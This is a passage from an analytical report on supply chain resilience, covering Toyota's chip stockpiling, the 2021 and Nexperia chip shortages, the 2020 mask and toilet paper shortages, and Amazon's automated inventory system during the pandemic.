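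Toyota had tried not to depend on one supplier, cutting the parts maker Denso's share of its electronic control systems from 74 percent in 1992 to 44 percent in 2007. But Denso and its competitors all bought the same microcontrollers from Naka, and so did Honda's three suppliers. By May, Nissan's output was back at the previous year's level, while Toyota's and Honda's were still down by more than half. Matsuo suggests that their suppliers' shared dependence on Naka may explain the difference.

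Toyota knew its direct suppliers and their suppliers, but generally nobody further up the chain. It needed a week to list 500 parts that would be hard to get, and three weeks to identify the damage to its supply chain, according to Science & Technology Office Tokyo's *Toyota looks to develop ways to disaster-proof its supply chains*. Managers made phone calls from a war room and put what they learned on Post-it notes on the walls, as Barrett (2021) recounts in *How Toyota kept making cars when the chips were down*. A Toyota executive, Shinichi Sasaki, later admitted that the company had wrongly assumed it had "a total grip" on its supply chain, Supply Chain Digest reported.

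Toyota's earlier experience had given it a reason to hold little stock. In 1997 a fire at Aisin Seiki, which made 80 to 90 percent of Toyota's supply of several brake parts, stopped 22 of Toyota's 30 assembly lines for three days. Other suppliers took over the work, and Toyota was running normally within a week. One official said, "We relearned that our system works," and the company decided that a second permanent source would cost too much.

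That approach failed with Naka because no other plant could quickly make the same chips. Carmakers accepted about one defect per million chips, compared with 200 per million in consumer electronics. They also certified individual production lines, and their suppliers wrote software that worked with only one chip. Renesas had lost more than $1.3 billion in each of the three years to March 2011, so it could hardly afford a spare line. Its customers would have gained most from one, but they were pressing for low prices. This problem, which no solver caused, looks like the resilience externality from the first section, in which a supplier can't charge for the full value of being reliable.

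Only a reserve measured in months could have covered the gap in chip supply. Renesas first expected to restart mass production in September, but other companies sent up to 2,500 people a day to help rebuild the plant, and it restarted in June. Microcontrollers take about two months to make, so the first shipments left in August, almost five months after the earthquake. Renesas later urged its customers to hold 3.5 to 4.5 months of chips.

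### What Toyota changed

Toyota first decided which parts to protect. It estimated that the earthquake had threatened its supply of more than 1,200 parts and materials and drew up a list of 500 priority items, including Renesas chips, according to Shirouzu's March 2021 Reuters report, *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down*.

Toyota then mapped its suppliers. By the summer of 2011 it had a database for estimating the effect of a stoppage at any factory in Japan. The database didn't cover Thailand, and when floods closed factories there that autumn, Toyota faced shortages of around 100 parts and again missed its production plans. In 2013 it developed a fuller system called Rescue (Reinforce Supply Chain Under Emergency). Two years later it was monitoring 4,000 essential components and 13,000 suppliers in Japan, some of them ten steps up the chain, according to Gardner Business Media.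 Toyota's head of procurement said that Rescue cut the time needed to locate a problem from two weeks to 12 hours. When a strong earthquake hit Niigata in June 2019, Toyota confirmed within half a day that its parts supply was intact, The Japan Times (2019) reported, though this was a fairly easy test because there was no damage to trace.

The third change was parallel sourcing, in which different suppliers make the same part for different vehicles, so that Toyota can move orders if one fails. Toyota also planned to increase its use of common parts that several plants could make. According to Supply Chain Dive, its chief financial officer, Kenta Kon, credited the company's regular reviews of substitute chips with softening the 2021 shortage.

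Toyota added stock for chips. Shirouzu's four unnamed sources said that suppliers had to hold two to six months' worth, depending on how long an order took to arrive. Kon gave a lower range of one to four months in *An Upward Revision Based on Doing "What We Should Do"* (2021), published in the company's own Toyota Times. The two ranges may refer to different chips. Chipmakers, traders and parts makers such as Denso hold the stock, and Toyota pays for it by giving back some of the price cuts it demands from suppliers each year.

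The usual safety stock formula would never produce a reserve this large. Suppose a plant uses 1,000 chips a day, with a standard deviation of 100, orders every day and waits 120 days for delivery. With a safety factor (z) of 2, the formula gives 2 × 100 × √121, or 2,200 chips, just over two days of use. But if deliveries stop and a replacement source needs 120 days, the plant needs 120,000 chips to keep running. To get that from the formula, a planner would have to set z at about 109, which no plausible shortage cost would justify. Toyota based its reserve on how long it might have to go without deliveries, which the formula does not account for.

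### Why carmakers ran short in 2021

Carmakers cancelled chip orders when sales collapsed in the spring of 2020. People stuck at home were buying computers and games consoles, so chipmakers sold the capacity to electronics firms instead. Car sales then recovered faster than carmakers had expected. Motor Finance's *Chip crisis*, an analysis of forecasts by the research firm GlobalData, puts the lead time for chips at about six months. A carmaker that reordered in July would therefore have waited until January even if its chipmaker had spare capacity.

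Chipmakers had little spare capacity. Their plants ran at more than 90 percent of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*. A carmaker that cancelled an order also lost its place in the queue, and an ordering rule based only on unsold cars and surplus parts leaves out that loss. Toyota gave its suppliers firm production plans for several months ahead and sometimes three-year forecasts, which may have helped it keep its place.

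The cancellations explain only part of the shortage. Motor Finance notes that car production began recovering in mid-2020 and chips had a six-month lead time, so the industry should have been in better shape by late 2021. But a winter storm closed chip plants in Texas in February 2021, a fire hit a Renesas plant in March, and COVID-19 closed plants in Malaysia and Vietnam in late summer. Buyers also ordered more than they needed, as Cisco's customers had done. Phil Amsrud, an analyst at IHS Markit, had heard that chipmakers were getting orders for enough chips to build close to 100 million cars a year, when carmakers probably needed enough for about 90 million.

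Carmakers gave the chips they had to their most profitable models. Compact cars lost 85 percent more output than their share of production would imply. Expensive vehicles tend to use more chips, so this choice may have reduced the total number of vehicles built. It made sense for profits, but profit was a narrow metric that left out the effect on people waiting for small cars.

### How long Toyota's reserve lasted

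General Motors had cut 278,000 vehicles from its production by the end of May 2021, and Ford had to halve its output in the second quarter. Toyota largely kept to its plans until May. Its output for the first half of the year was only 2.7 percent lower than in the first half of 2019, while Inovev's *In the first half of 2021, the global production remains down 12%* reports that world output fell 11.8 percent.

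Honda is a useful comparison because the 2011 earthquake hurt it as badly as it hurt Toyota. Shirouzu lists Honda among the carmakers that had to slow or stop some production by March 2021. Honda (2021) reports that it built 14 percent fewer cars in Japan in the first half of 2021 than in the first half of 2020, when the pandemic was already holding down production.

The Renesas fire in March 2021 came closer to a repeat of 2011 because it was at the Naka plant, which the earthquake had also damaged. The plant didn't return to full production until the end of June, but Kon said in May that Toyota foresaw no major impact. However, the fire did much less damage than the earthquake and affected one supplier instead of hundreds.

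Toyota's advantage narrowed in the autumn. The Japan Times (2021) reported that in August Toyota cut its September production plan by 360,000 vehicles, or about 40 percent, citing the chip shortage and COVID-19 in Southeast Asia. It built 512,765 vehicles in September, 39 percent fewer than a year earlier. October's output was down 26 percent.

The Drive suggested that the September cut might mean Toyota's chips had run out sooner than expected. Toyota later blamed parts shortages caused by the pandemic in Southeast Asia, and its chip reserve would not have helped if other parts were missing. The evidence of a chip shortage is clearer for early 2022, when Toyota cut about 150,000 vehicles from its February plan and blamed demand for semiconductors across all industries. The reserve therefore seems to have protected Toyota for at least the first half of 2021, but the date it ran out is uncertain.

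A reserve of a few months' chips can last much longer if deliveries fall but don't stop. A company with a four-month reserve can keep going for eight months if it still receives half the chips it needs, and for 16 months if it receives three-quarters. If deliveries stop, as they did from Naka in 2011, the reserve lasts only four months.

| Measure | Toyota | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Output in the first half of 2021, compared with the first half of 2019 | Down 2.7% | World output down 11.8% |
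| Output in 2021, compared with 2020 | Up 9.4% | Volkswagen down 6.9% |
| Cut in the forecast for 2021 output between the first and fourth quarters | 890,000 vehicles | Volkswagen 1.4 million, Ford 1.1 million |

Toyota's advantage looks smaller in the last row than in the other two. Over the whole year, it lost 890,000 vehicles, or roughly 8 or 9 percent of what it would otherwise have built, compared with about 10 percent for the industry and 14 percent for Volkswagen.

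Toyota had other advantages besides its reserve. It had designed and made some of its own chips for three decades, so it understood what it was buying, and it had owned a small stake in Renesas since a rescue that Renesas announced in 2012. Toyota may also have gained partly by leaving its rivals with fewer chips. According to Shirouzu's source, Harman, which makes car audio systems, had to put Toyota first under their agreement, and the chips it set aside for Toyota weren't available to anyone else.

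### The fall from 40 days of stock to five

In September 2021 the US Department of Commerce asked chip producers and buyers about the shortage and received more than 150 responses. Buyers' median inventory of the products they found hardest to get had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to less than five days in 2021. The department's press release, *Commerce Semiconductor Data Confirms Urgent Need*, presents this as the median for chip users in general, but the fuller account limits it to those products.

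Buyers chose these products because they were scarce in 2021, so stocks of them were bound to look low that year. The figures exclude chips that remained easy to buy. The respondents also came from several industries, including medical devices, and the department gives no separate figure for carmakers.

The survey is good evidence that the shortage ran down buyers' stocks. It doesn't show that they were small beforehand, and 40 days is within the range of one to four months that Kon gave for Toyota. The department also found that demand for these chips was as much as 17 percent higher in 2021 than in 2019, without a matching rise in supply. If supply had stayed flat while use rose by the full 17 percent, a buyer with 40 days of stock would have run out after 40/0.17 days, or about eight months. Doubling the stock would have delayed that by another eight months, but the underlying problem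 was a lack of chip plants.

Five days of stock was still dangerous. The department warned that if an overseas chip plant closed for two or three weeks, a factory with three to five days of chips could have to stop work. By late 2021 chip users were fragile, but mostly because the shortage had already used up their spare stock.

### Whether stockpiling contradicts just-in-time

Shirouzu described Toyota as ready to abandon its own rules when it came to chips. A Toyota spokesman called the reserve "a classic lean solution", arguing that lean inventories help a company notice risks and deal with the worst ones. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Holding months of chips contradicts just-in-time if the term means keeping as little stock as possible, but fits it well if the aim is to keep stock only of parts that can't be replenished quickly. A car has about 30,000 parts, so even a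 list of 500 priority items leaves most parts without special treatment.

The spokesman's account is somewhat oversimplified, though. Low stocks revealed Toyota's dependence on Naka only when the plant failed, and that failure was expensive. Keeping the reserve at suppliers also keeps it off Toyota's own books, so Toyota looks leaner than its supply chain is.

Some researchers doubt that holding more stock is the right remedy. Matsuo cites Yossi Sheffi and James Rice, who warn that moving from just-in-time to "just-in-case" inventory harms quality. Matsuo also cites Takahiro Fujimoto, who would rather make designs easy to move so that another plant can take over production. That approach helps when a fire or an earthquake closes one plant, but it would have helped much less in 2021, when nearly every chip plant was already at full capacity.

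Matsuo accepts that rapid repair works for most of Toyota's parts but argues that Toyota should directly manage the total stock of a few critical ones. He says Renesas, Denso and Toyota would otherwise struggle to find incentives that led them to hold the right amount between them. Toyota's continuity plan is close to his proposal, since Toyota sets the quantity of chips and pays for it while its suppliers store them.

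Other carmakers had the same warning in 2011. Schreffler (2021), in *Japanese Automakers Facing New Challenges in Decade Since Earthquake*, reports that the Japanese industry fixed what it could and decided that planning for another once-in-a-generation event was not a priority. After the 2021 shortage, Ford and General Motors announced partnerships with chipmakers, and a group led by BMW and the software company SAP began building Catena-X, a shared supplier database for its members. These steps can give carmakers better information and perhaps higher priority when chips are scarce, but they don't increase chip inventories.

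### The Nexperia dispute

The next test came in late 2025 and involved much simpler chips. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes diodes, transistors and other cheap components that carmakers use in large numbers. After the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia's management, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese operations. Nexperia's European side then stopped sending those operations wafers, the discs that chips are cut from. About 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments had come from a plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

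The little direct evidence on how many of these chips carmakers held at the time suggests that not all of them had built large reserves. Honda halted a plant in Mexico less than four weeks after China imposed its ban, so even a company that had lived through 2011 and 2021 had only weeks of some parts. In July 2026 Liu reported in *Auto chip demand recovers, but restocking remains elusive* that, according to suppliers, carmakers and their parts makers were still buying mostly for immediate needs and hadn't begun to rebuild their stocks more fully. A company with plenty of chips would also buy only what it needed, but suppliers wouldn't be waiting for it to restock.

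The kind of chip may help explain this. A missing diode can stop a car plant, as a missing microcontroller can, but a planner who ranks parts by how hard they are to make would put diodes near the bottom and microcontrollers near the top. The danger here came from how much of the supply passed through one city. Optimization didn't cause the dispute, but carmakers could have afforded much more protection against it. These parts are so cheap that a few months' supply would have cost little compared with a day of lost production.

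The dispute was still unresolved in September 2026, and Nexperia was splitting into two businesses. The Dutch company lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries and booked $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). The Chinese side announced in August 2026 that it had rebuilt a local wafer supply after 330 days of disruption, as DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026) reported. The disruption lasted more than twice as long as Naka took to resume shipments in 2011, and much longer than the six months at the top of Toyota's range.

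By November 2026 carmakers were short of basic chips for another reason. Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said the company was "totally oversubscribed" because some competitors had moved capacity away from its kind of chips and AI data centres were absorbing supply (Claims Journal, *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain*, 2026). As in 2020, another industry was taking capacity that carmakers needed. Carmakers hadn't cancelled their orders first this time, but they had little stock because they had bought only for immediate needs.

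## Masks and toilet paper in 2020

In the spring of 2020, American hospitals ran short of masks and supermarkets ran out of toilet paper. Hospitals ran short mainly because they used far more masks than any normal reserve could cover, just as foreign supplies became scarce. The toilet paper shortage began mostly with households stocking up. Thin stocks brought on both shortages sooner, and a purchasing veteran who wrote in Supply Chain Dive that "we have become too lean" blamed thin stocks for both.

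### How hospitals bought masks

A surgical mask fits loosely and mainly protects other people from the wearer. An N95 respirator seals against the face and filters out 95 percent of airborne particles. The US International Trade Commission (USITC) estimated that before the pandemic, US healthcare bought only 22 to 42 million N95s a year, out of a national market of about 445 million. Industries such as mining and construction bought most of the rest.

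Hospitals kept few supplies on site and relied on regular deliveries. Their distributors typically held enough surgical masks for 30 to 90 days of normal orders. Most hospitals bought through purchasing groups, which pool orders to get lower prices. *Fool Me Twice*, an article about hospital supply chains, describes mask and gown makers as competing hard for very slim margins. The cheapest producers of surgical masks were abroad, and imports, mostly from China, met about 85 percent of US demand. US factories, however, supplied about 80 percent of the N95 market, though mainly for industrial customers.

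Cohen and Rodgers (2020), in *Contributing Factors to Personal Protective Equipment Shortages during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, trace the low stocks to hospital budgets. US law requires employers to provide protective equipment free of charge. A hospital can bill a patient or insurer for a catheter but must pay for a nurse's mask itself, so it has a reason to buy as few masks as possible. In newsvendor terms, the hospital bears the full cost of a leftover mask (Co) but only part of the cost of a missing one (Cu), because an infected nurse can also infect patients and other people. The hospital's budget is therefore a narrow metric, whether or not anyone used a solver to set order quantities.

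### The national stockpile

The federal government had a reserve for emergencies, the Strategic National Stockpile. During the 2009 flu pandemic it sent out 85 million N95s, and it never replaced most of them, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. In early March 2020 it held about 12 million usable N95s, 5 million expired ones and 30 million surgical masks. (Cohen and Rodgers give 30 million N95s, which may be a confusion with the surgical masks.)

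The stockpile had a budget of about $600 million a year and a growing list of threats to cover. Its advisers recommended spending the money on products it couldn't buy quickly in an emergency, such as treatments for anthrax and smallpox, and leaving masks to the commercial market. *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned To Respond Effectively* (2023), an audit by the health department's Office of Inspector General, found that this policy left a gap. Hospitals were counting on distributors, distributors on factories, and the stockpile on the commercial market, so they all relied on the same small supply of masks as a backup.

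Officials had warning of the shortages. In August 2019, federal agencies and states rehearsed a flu pandemic in the Crimson Contagion exercise. They concluded that manufacturers couldn't meet demand and that other countries would keep supplies for their own citizens. The Department of Health and Human Services circulated its report on the exercise in January 2020, the month the first US cases of COVID-19 appeared. Between March 11 and March 24, the Strategic National Stockpile shipped about 90 percent of its relevant supplies.

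### The size of the mask shortage

Premier (2020), a company that runs a purchasing group, surveyed 1,591 hospitals in mid-March. Hospitals treating COVID-19 patients were using up to 17 times as many N95s as usual and 3.3 times as many surgical masks. The average hospital had enough N95s for 23 days, but those with COVID-19 patients had enough for only three.

A three-day supply may not be evidence of reckless purchasing. If hospitals counted days at their new rate of use, three days' supply at 17 times normal use would last 51 days at the normal rate. The survey also came too late to show what hospitals normally held. According to USITC, they had increased their N95 purchases by 400 percent in January and by another 585 percent in February.

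If all US healthcare had used N95s at 17 times the normal rate, it would have needed about 31 to 60 million a month. The USITC estimated that US factories made 30 million a month in 2019, while *One Year Later* (Stubblefield 2021) gives 20 million. Even if none had gone to industry, that output would have met between a third and nearly all of healthcare's needs. Care homes and ambulance crews that had rarely used N95s also wanted them.

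USITC's figures imply that monthly demand for surgical masks rose from about 124 million to about 400 million, an increase of 276 million. China normally supplied nearly three-quarters of the market, so a complete halt in its exports would have cut monthly supply by about 93 million. In that worst case, extra demand would account for three-quarters of the shortage and lost Chinese supplies for one-quarter.

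Distributors' stocks would have filled that gap for about ten days if they held a 30-day supply, or 30 days if they held a 90-day supply. Raising every distributor from a 30-day to a 90-day supply would therefore have postponed the shortage by about three weeks. The shortage lasted for months, and some distributors still couldn't get enough surgical masks in September.

Governments and manufacturers couldn't end the shortage quickly. At least 51 countries had some form of export control on protective equipment in June. Weekly flights from China to the United States fell from more than 300 in January to eight in August, and one importer's air freight cost rose from 35 cents a mask to more than $2. US factories also lacked meltblown fabric, the material that filters the air. Less than 1 percent of US meltblown capacity had gone into N95s, and starting a new production line took nine months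 or longer. By May, 87 percent of nurses in a survey cited by Cohen and Rodgers had reused a disposable mask or respirator.

### Whether a large enough reserve was affordable

Defenders of lean purchasing can reply that nobody could have afforded to stock for such a peak. *Mask or no mask for COVID-19* cites estimates by Carias and colleagues that a severe US flu pandemic would require between 1.7 and 7.3 billion respirators. N95s cost a little under $1 each before the pandemic, so a reserve of 3.5 billion, the number officials used for planning, would have cost roughly $3.5 billion. Replacing the masks every five years would cost $700 million a year, more than the stockpile's annual budget.

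A reserve only has to last until factories catch up with demand, so it is much cheaper than one that would last a whole pandemic.

| Reserve of N95s | Number | Cost at $1 each | How long it lasts at 17 times normal healthcare use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days of normal healthcare use | 5–10 million | $5–10 million | 5 days |
| National stockpile in March 2020 | 12 million | $12 million | 6–12 days |
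| 30 days at 17 times normal use | 31–60 million | $31–60 million | 30 days |
| Amount the stockpile sent out in 2009 | 85 million | $85 million | 6–12 weeks |

Restoring the stockpile to 85 million N95s would have required another 73 million, which would have cost about an eighth of one year's budget, excluding storage. If used from mid-March, they would have lasted until between late April and early June. In June the largest US producer, 3M, made 50 million N95s, up from 22 million a month in 2019. A reserve of that size could therefore have covered much of the wait for production to increase. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the government would have kept the masks only for existing healthcare users.

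Reusable masks were also an option. *Stockpiling Supplies for the Next Influenza Pandemic* describes how one health system's planners assumed that relying on disposable N95s alone would be too expensive or impossible in a global shortage. They chose reusable rubber masks with replaceable filters for staff with long exposure, and estimated that they needed about 1,000 for every 50,000 patients served. Stockpiling enough masks for the peak was unaffordable, but that doesn't justify a reserve that could run out in a week or two.

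### Why toilet paper disappeared

Toilet paper sells at a steady rate, so the usual formula gives a very low safety stock. Suppose a shop sells 100 packs a day, with a standard deviation of 15, orders daily and waits three days for delivery. With a safety factor of 2, its safety stock is 2 × 15 × √4, or 60 packs. If sales double, the extra demand uses up the safety stock before the first day ends.

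Georgia-Pacific, one of the largest toilet paper producers, said retail demand rose to "about two times" its normal level, according to ABC13's *One of the world's largest suppliers says this is reason*. Sales can double without many people hoarding. If every household buys an extra two weeks' supply over a fortnight, sales double for that fortnight. These buyers, like the customers who placed duplicate orders for Cisco's equipment, help create the shortage they are trying to protect themselves against.

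Offices and schools were closing too, which moved some toilet paper use into homes. Producers make household and commercial paper separately. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution describes commercial paper as a mix of recycled paper and some virgin fibre, while household paper is softer, has several plies and comes mostly from imported eucalyptus. Workplaces also buy much larger rolls, so a surplus in empty offices did little to ease shortages in supermarkets.

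Georgia-Pacific calculated that demand for household paper would rise 40 percent if people used only the bathroom at home. Other figures suggest a smaller effect. Tissue360º's *Coronavirus to Alter Global Toilet Paper & Tissue Production* (2020) reported that household toilet paper takes up 51 percent of the world's tissue-making capacity and commercial toilet paper 7 percent. If all commercial use moved into homes, household demand would rise by about 14 percent. The US figure could be higher, since Americans may use more toilet paper at work than the world average. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Scott's toilet paper plant is on a roll in Chester* (2020) reported that Kimberly-Clark's consumer tissue sales rose 11 percent in the first nine months of 2020, while sales at its division for workplaces and institutions fell 8 percent. But those figures include facial tissue and two months from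 before the closures.

When toilet paper sales doubled, the move from offices to homes accounted for between 14 and 40 percent of the increase, and stocking up accounted for the rest. The move probably mattered more later, when many households had all the spare rolls they wanted but still used more paper at home.

Mills could raise their output, but not double it for long. Georgia-Pacific and other producers restarted idle machines. Kimberly-Clark's mill in Chester, Pennsylvania, ran at full capacity and offered fewer kinds of packaging so that it had to stop its lines less often. Going further would have required new machinery, and no producer would build a new paper line for a spike in demand that might last a few weeks. *The challenge of plumbing the toilet-paper pipeline* (Lashinsky and Pressman, 2020) points out that such a line costs vastly more than an increase in detergent production.

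### What inventory rules caused

The first of the three questions about over-optimization is whether an optimizer or its target made the margin thin. For toilet paper, the answer is mostly yes, because retailers had little reason to store a bulky product with steady sales and producers had little reason to pay for idle machines. For masks, cost targets kept stocks low at hospitals and distributors, but other causes of the shortage did not come from an inventory formula. The stockpile was small because of its budget and its policy on commercial goods, production moved to China because it was cheaper there, and governments chose to restrict exports.

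Removing the profit motive from hospital purchasing, as Cohen and Rodgers recommend, would address only part of the problem, because the national stockpile ran out even though it was not run for profit.

The second question is whether thin inventories caused the harm. Two extra weeks of toilet paper in shops and warehouses could have covered two weeks of doubled sales, and full shelves might have calmed people down. Two extra weeks of masks would have made much less difference. Lean inventory therefore explains the toilet paper shortage better, but the consequences of that shortage were minor. Shoppers who found no toilet paper usually had some left at home and could come back later, while nurses without respirators still had to treat patients. Shops may have been right not to pay for extra toilet paper stock.

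The best evidence on how better-stocked operators fared is about masks and comes from Asia. *Personal protective equipment stockpile practices* (Walker, Toner and colleagues, 2025) names Singapore and South Korea as places that kept steadier supplies of protective equipment through the pandemic. Singapore's reserve covers three to six months. Taiwan requires medical facilities to hold 30 days of supplies at the rate they would use them in an epidemic. If that rate is 17 times normal, those supplies would last 510 days in ordinary use. The comparison favours bigger reserves but does not isolate their effect, because these places also differed from the United States in the size of their outbreaks and in how they controlled supplies. Taiwan, for example, restricted mask exports. There is no similar comparison for toilet paper.

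### What happened to the corrections

The federal government allocated $6.1 billion of pandemic relief money to stockpile supplies in the 2020 and 2021 fiscal years, Healthcare Dive reported. By late November 2020, the stockpile held about 142 million N95s, according to Wyoming Public Media (2020). That was about 12 times what it had in March. But relief money is temporary, and the Inspector General's audit recommended a larger annual budget because the old one hadn't kept pace with the stockpile's responsibilities.

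New York and California have required hospitals to hold 90 days of protective equipment. Walker and colleagues mention both requirements in their 2025 review but don't say whether either is still in force. If a hospital counts 90 days at its ordinary rate of use, its N95s could last about five days in a surge as severe as that of March 2020. A 30-day rule like Taiwan's would protect the hospital for much longer.

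Taiwan also makes a large reserve cheaper by releasing the oldest stock for use before it expires. This recovers between a quarter and a half of the cost of surgical masks, N95s and gowns. Australia rotates only its respirators and expects to save less than 1 percent of its costs over ten years.

New factories had the most trouble. US output of N95s reached 150 million a month by the end of 2020, and up to 20 new companies won approval to make them. Then demand fell. Monthly imports dropped from 620 million in July 2020 to 76 million in March 2021, and the average import price fell from $1.85 to $0.36. Stubblefield reports that the new companies struggled to find customers because hospitals had long-term contracts with familiar brands and had become used to reusing respirators. The companies couldn't easily find other buyers, since the government restricted exports until the end of June 2021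 and Facebook and Google had banned advertisements for N95s.

Prestige Ameritech, a Texas mask maker, had expanded during the 2009 pandemic without guaranteed later orders and got into financial difficulty when demand collapsed. In 2020, several producers told the US International Trade Commission they wanted multi-year contracts before investing. In 2023, Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, began paying hospitals towards the extra cost of US-made surgical N95s, which gives US producers some help against cheaper imports. It is unclear how many of the factories that opened in 2020 were still making masks in 2026.

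The toilet paper supply needed less correction than the mask supply. When infections rose again late in 2020, many shops limited how much each customer could buy, and the shortages were milder than in March. Lashinsky and Pressman reported that Procter & Gamble planned to use more data to spot jumps in demand earlier. An earlier warning would give its mills a few more days to prepare, but they would still have the same number of machines.

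## Amazon's automated buying system before, during and after the pandemic

In early 2020 Amazon had plenty of data on customer demand and one of the largest automated buying systems in the world. The company still ran short of warehouse space and workers for much of that year and the next. It then built so much space that by May 2022 it was trying to sublet some.

### How software took over the buying

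A group called Supply Chain Optimization Technologies (SCOT) runs the system. Its software forecasts demand for hundreds of millions of products, determines which to stock and how many to buy, distributes them among warehouses, and calculates the delivery date each customer sees.

In 2011 Amazon's revenue was nearly $48 billion, and its staff still managed much of the stock by hand. Amazon Science's *Solving some of the largest, most complex operations problems*, a company history of the Supply Chain Optimization Technologies (SCOT) group, describes the move to automated buying. SCOT began with several months of randomized trials on media products, in which its algorithms managed some products and staff managed the others in the usual way. Staff could override the algorithms but did so for only a small percentage of decisions, and Amazon extended the method to groceries and other categories.

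Around 2014, someone at a senior meeting suggested automating these categories completely, and someone else replied, "All hell will break loose." Amazon went ahead, and it reports that more products were in stock and costs fell. It automated most of its other retail buying over the next few years. In 2022, SCOT's leaders gave a talk on "hands-off-the-wheel automation", according to Amazon Science.

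The randomized comparison is good evidence that the software outperformed the old method, although Amazon gives no figures for the gain. The low override rate is weaker evidence, because it shows only that staff found the orders acceptable. Neither could show how the system would perform in a shock, since the trials took place in ordinary years.

The buying rule was conventional. When Amazon's researchers first tested a learned policy on real orders, they compared it with the newsvendor rule then in production, according to *Deep Inventory Management*.

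That rule needs a forecast of demand, including sales missed when a product runs out. Online shops can estimate missed sales better than most retailers because they can count the people who viewed a product while it was out of stock. Suppose 1,000 people view a product while it is available and 80 buy it. If another 500 view it after it sells out, the same 8 percent conversion rate implies 40 lost sales, so the corrected demand is 120. This estimate is reliable only if the conversion rate is stable. In a panic, people who look at toilet paper are probably much more likely to buy it than they were a month before, which would make the corrected figure too low.

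SCOT also built most of its systems on the simplifying assumption that demand for each item is independent of demand for the others. Jeffrey Maurer, who led inventory planning, acknowledged that this isn't true, because shoppers who find one product sold out switch to another.

Assuming that demand for each product is independent also makes total demand look much steadier than it is. Suppose a retailer sells 10,000 products, each with mean demand of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. If demand is independent across products, total demand averages one million with a standard deviation of 20 × √10,000, or 2,000. If every pair of products has a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation is about 63,000. An event that raises demand for everything by 40 percent adds 400,000 units, which is 200 standard deviations in the first case and about six in the second. Amazon also predicts its overall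 sales, so its planners didn't have to rely on a sum like this one. But a rule that sets each order separately doesn't account for the shelf space the other orders will need.

### The shift in early 2020

At the end of February 2020, products related to COVID-19 took less than a week to fill the top ten Amazon search terms in several countries. Rael Cline, chief executive of the advertising consultancy Nozzle, called it "an incredible transition in the space of five days", according to the Benton Institute's news summary *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*.

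Amazon's sales growth then jumped "almost overnight" from about 20 percent a year to about 40 percent, and stayed there from May 2020 to May 2021. Its finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, gave investors these figures in April 2022 (MarketBeat, *Amazon.com Q1 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2022). The number of items sold grew even faster, by around 45 to 50 percent, because people were buying so many gloves and cleaning products. Warehouse work depends on the number of items, so the revenue figures understate how much it grew.

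SCOT's forecasters were used to sudden peaks, such as the annual Prime Day sale, but Amazon picks that sale's date, products and discounts in advance. Around this time, the forecasters were also introducing models that search a product's history for the periods most relevant to the one being forecast. This helps with Christmas or Prime Day, but in March 2020 the history contained no similar period.

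Lack of space soon became a bigger problem than forecasting. During 2020 its warehouses were so full that it accepted only essential products from outside sellers and refused the rest, according to a Reuters report carried by FashionNetwork (2022).

Eisenach, Ghai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management*, describe the standard way to fit many products into one building. The optimizer charges each product an internal rent for the space it uses, called a shadow price, and raises the rent until everything fits. In the newsvendor rule, an extra unit must then earn its rent as well as cover the risk of going unsold. If the rent is λ per unit, the seller should stop adding stock when

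F(Q) = (Cu − λ)/(Cu + Co).

Ten products like the one in the first section, each with a shortage cost (Cu) of 4, a leftover cost (Co) of 1 and a target of 117, need space for about 1,170 units. If the building holds only 1,100, a rent of 0.54 per unit lowers each target to 110, so the stock fits. The same rent lowers the target for a product with a Cu of 99 only from 147 to 143.

Now suppose that demand for all ten products doubles. Whichever products the building holds will sell out, the rent rises to nearly 4, and a better forecast of total demand is almost useless. The important decision is which products get the space. The rent prioritises goods whose shortages do the most harm only if the objective includes that harm. The objective in *Deep Inventory Management* counts sales revenue and purchase costs, so baby food gets space ahead of a camera lens only if it earns more.

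### What Amazon changed

SCOT adjusted its software to give priority to goods that customers needed quickly. AWS's *How peak events like Prime Day helped Amazon navigate the pandemic* gives baby food and camera lenses as examples. This changed the optimizer's objective. People decided that some shortages mattered more than others, and the optimizer applied that decision across the catalogue.

The group also relied much more on Adaptive Capacity Control, a tool it had developed by 2019 to plan stock before the Black Friday sales. Yan Xia, a scientist at SCOT, said that its use went from "maybe two countries eight weeks a year" to about a dozen countries all year round, or roughly 39 times as much. To keep up, the team started each calculation from recent data instead of from scratch. It also simulated less than 5 percent of the items and used the results to predict how the rest would respond.

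Outside sellers were harder to manage. Amazon stores and ships goods for millions of them through its Fulfillment by Amazon service, which accounted for about 60 percent of the store's sales. These sellers choose their own products, prices and quantities but share Amazon's warehouses. When space was scarce, Amazon limited how much they could restock, which shifted part of the burden onto them. If sellers expect tighter limits later, they may send in extra stock while they can, as in the rationing game that Lee and colleagues described.

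Nearly everything known about these changes comes from Amazon, which credits its forecasts, its algorithms and its "unparalleled distribution capacity" with getting it through the pandemic. But in April 2022, two years after the first surge, Olsavsky told investors that delivery speeds were only then approaching the level of early 2020. He also described labour and physical space as bottlenecks for much of 2020 and 2021. During that time Amazon doubled the size of its operations and nearly doubled its workforce to 1.6 million. In 2020 SCOT also introduced a redesigned system for setting stock levels across several layers of warehouses. Because so much changed at once, outsiders cannot measure how much the software contributed to the recovery, but the slow return of delivery speed suggests that much of the recovery came from new buildings and staff.

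### Forecasting models at other companies

Like Amazon's models, those at the clothing retailer Stitch Fix fell behind. The company uses software to recommend clothes to thousands of human stylists, who make the final choice for each customer. In one quarter of 2020, its sales of leggings, yoga pants and similar clothes rose 350 percent. Tatsiana Maskalevich, the company's data science director, said the models hadn't caught up, so the stylists had to anticipate what customers wanted (Pressman, 2020, *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior*).

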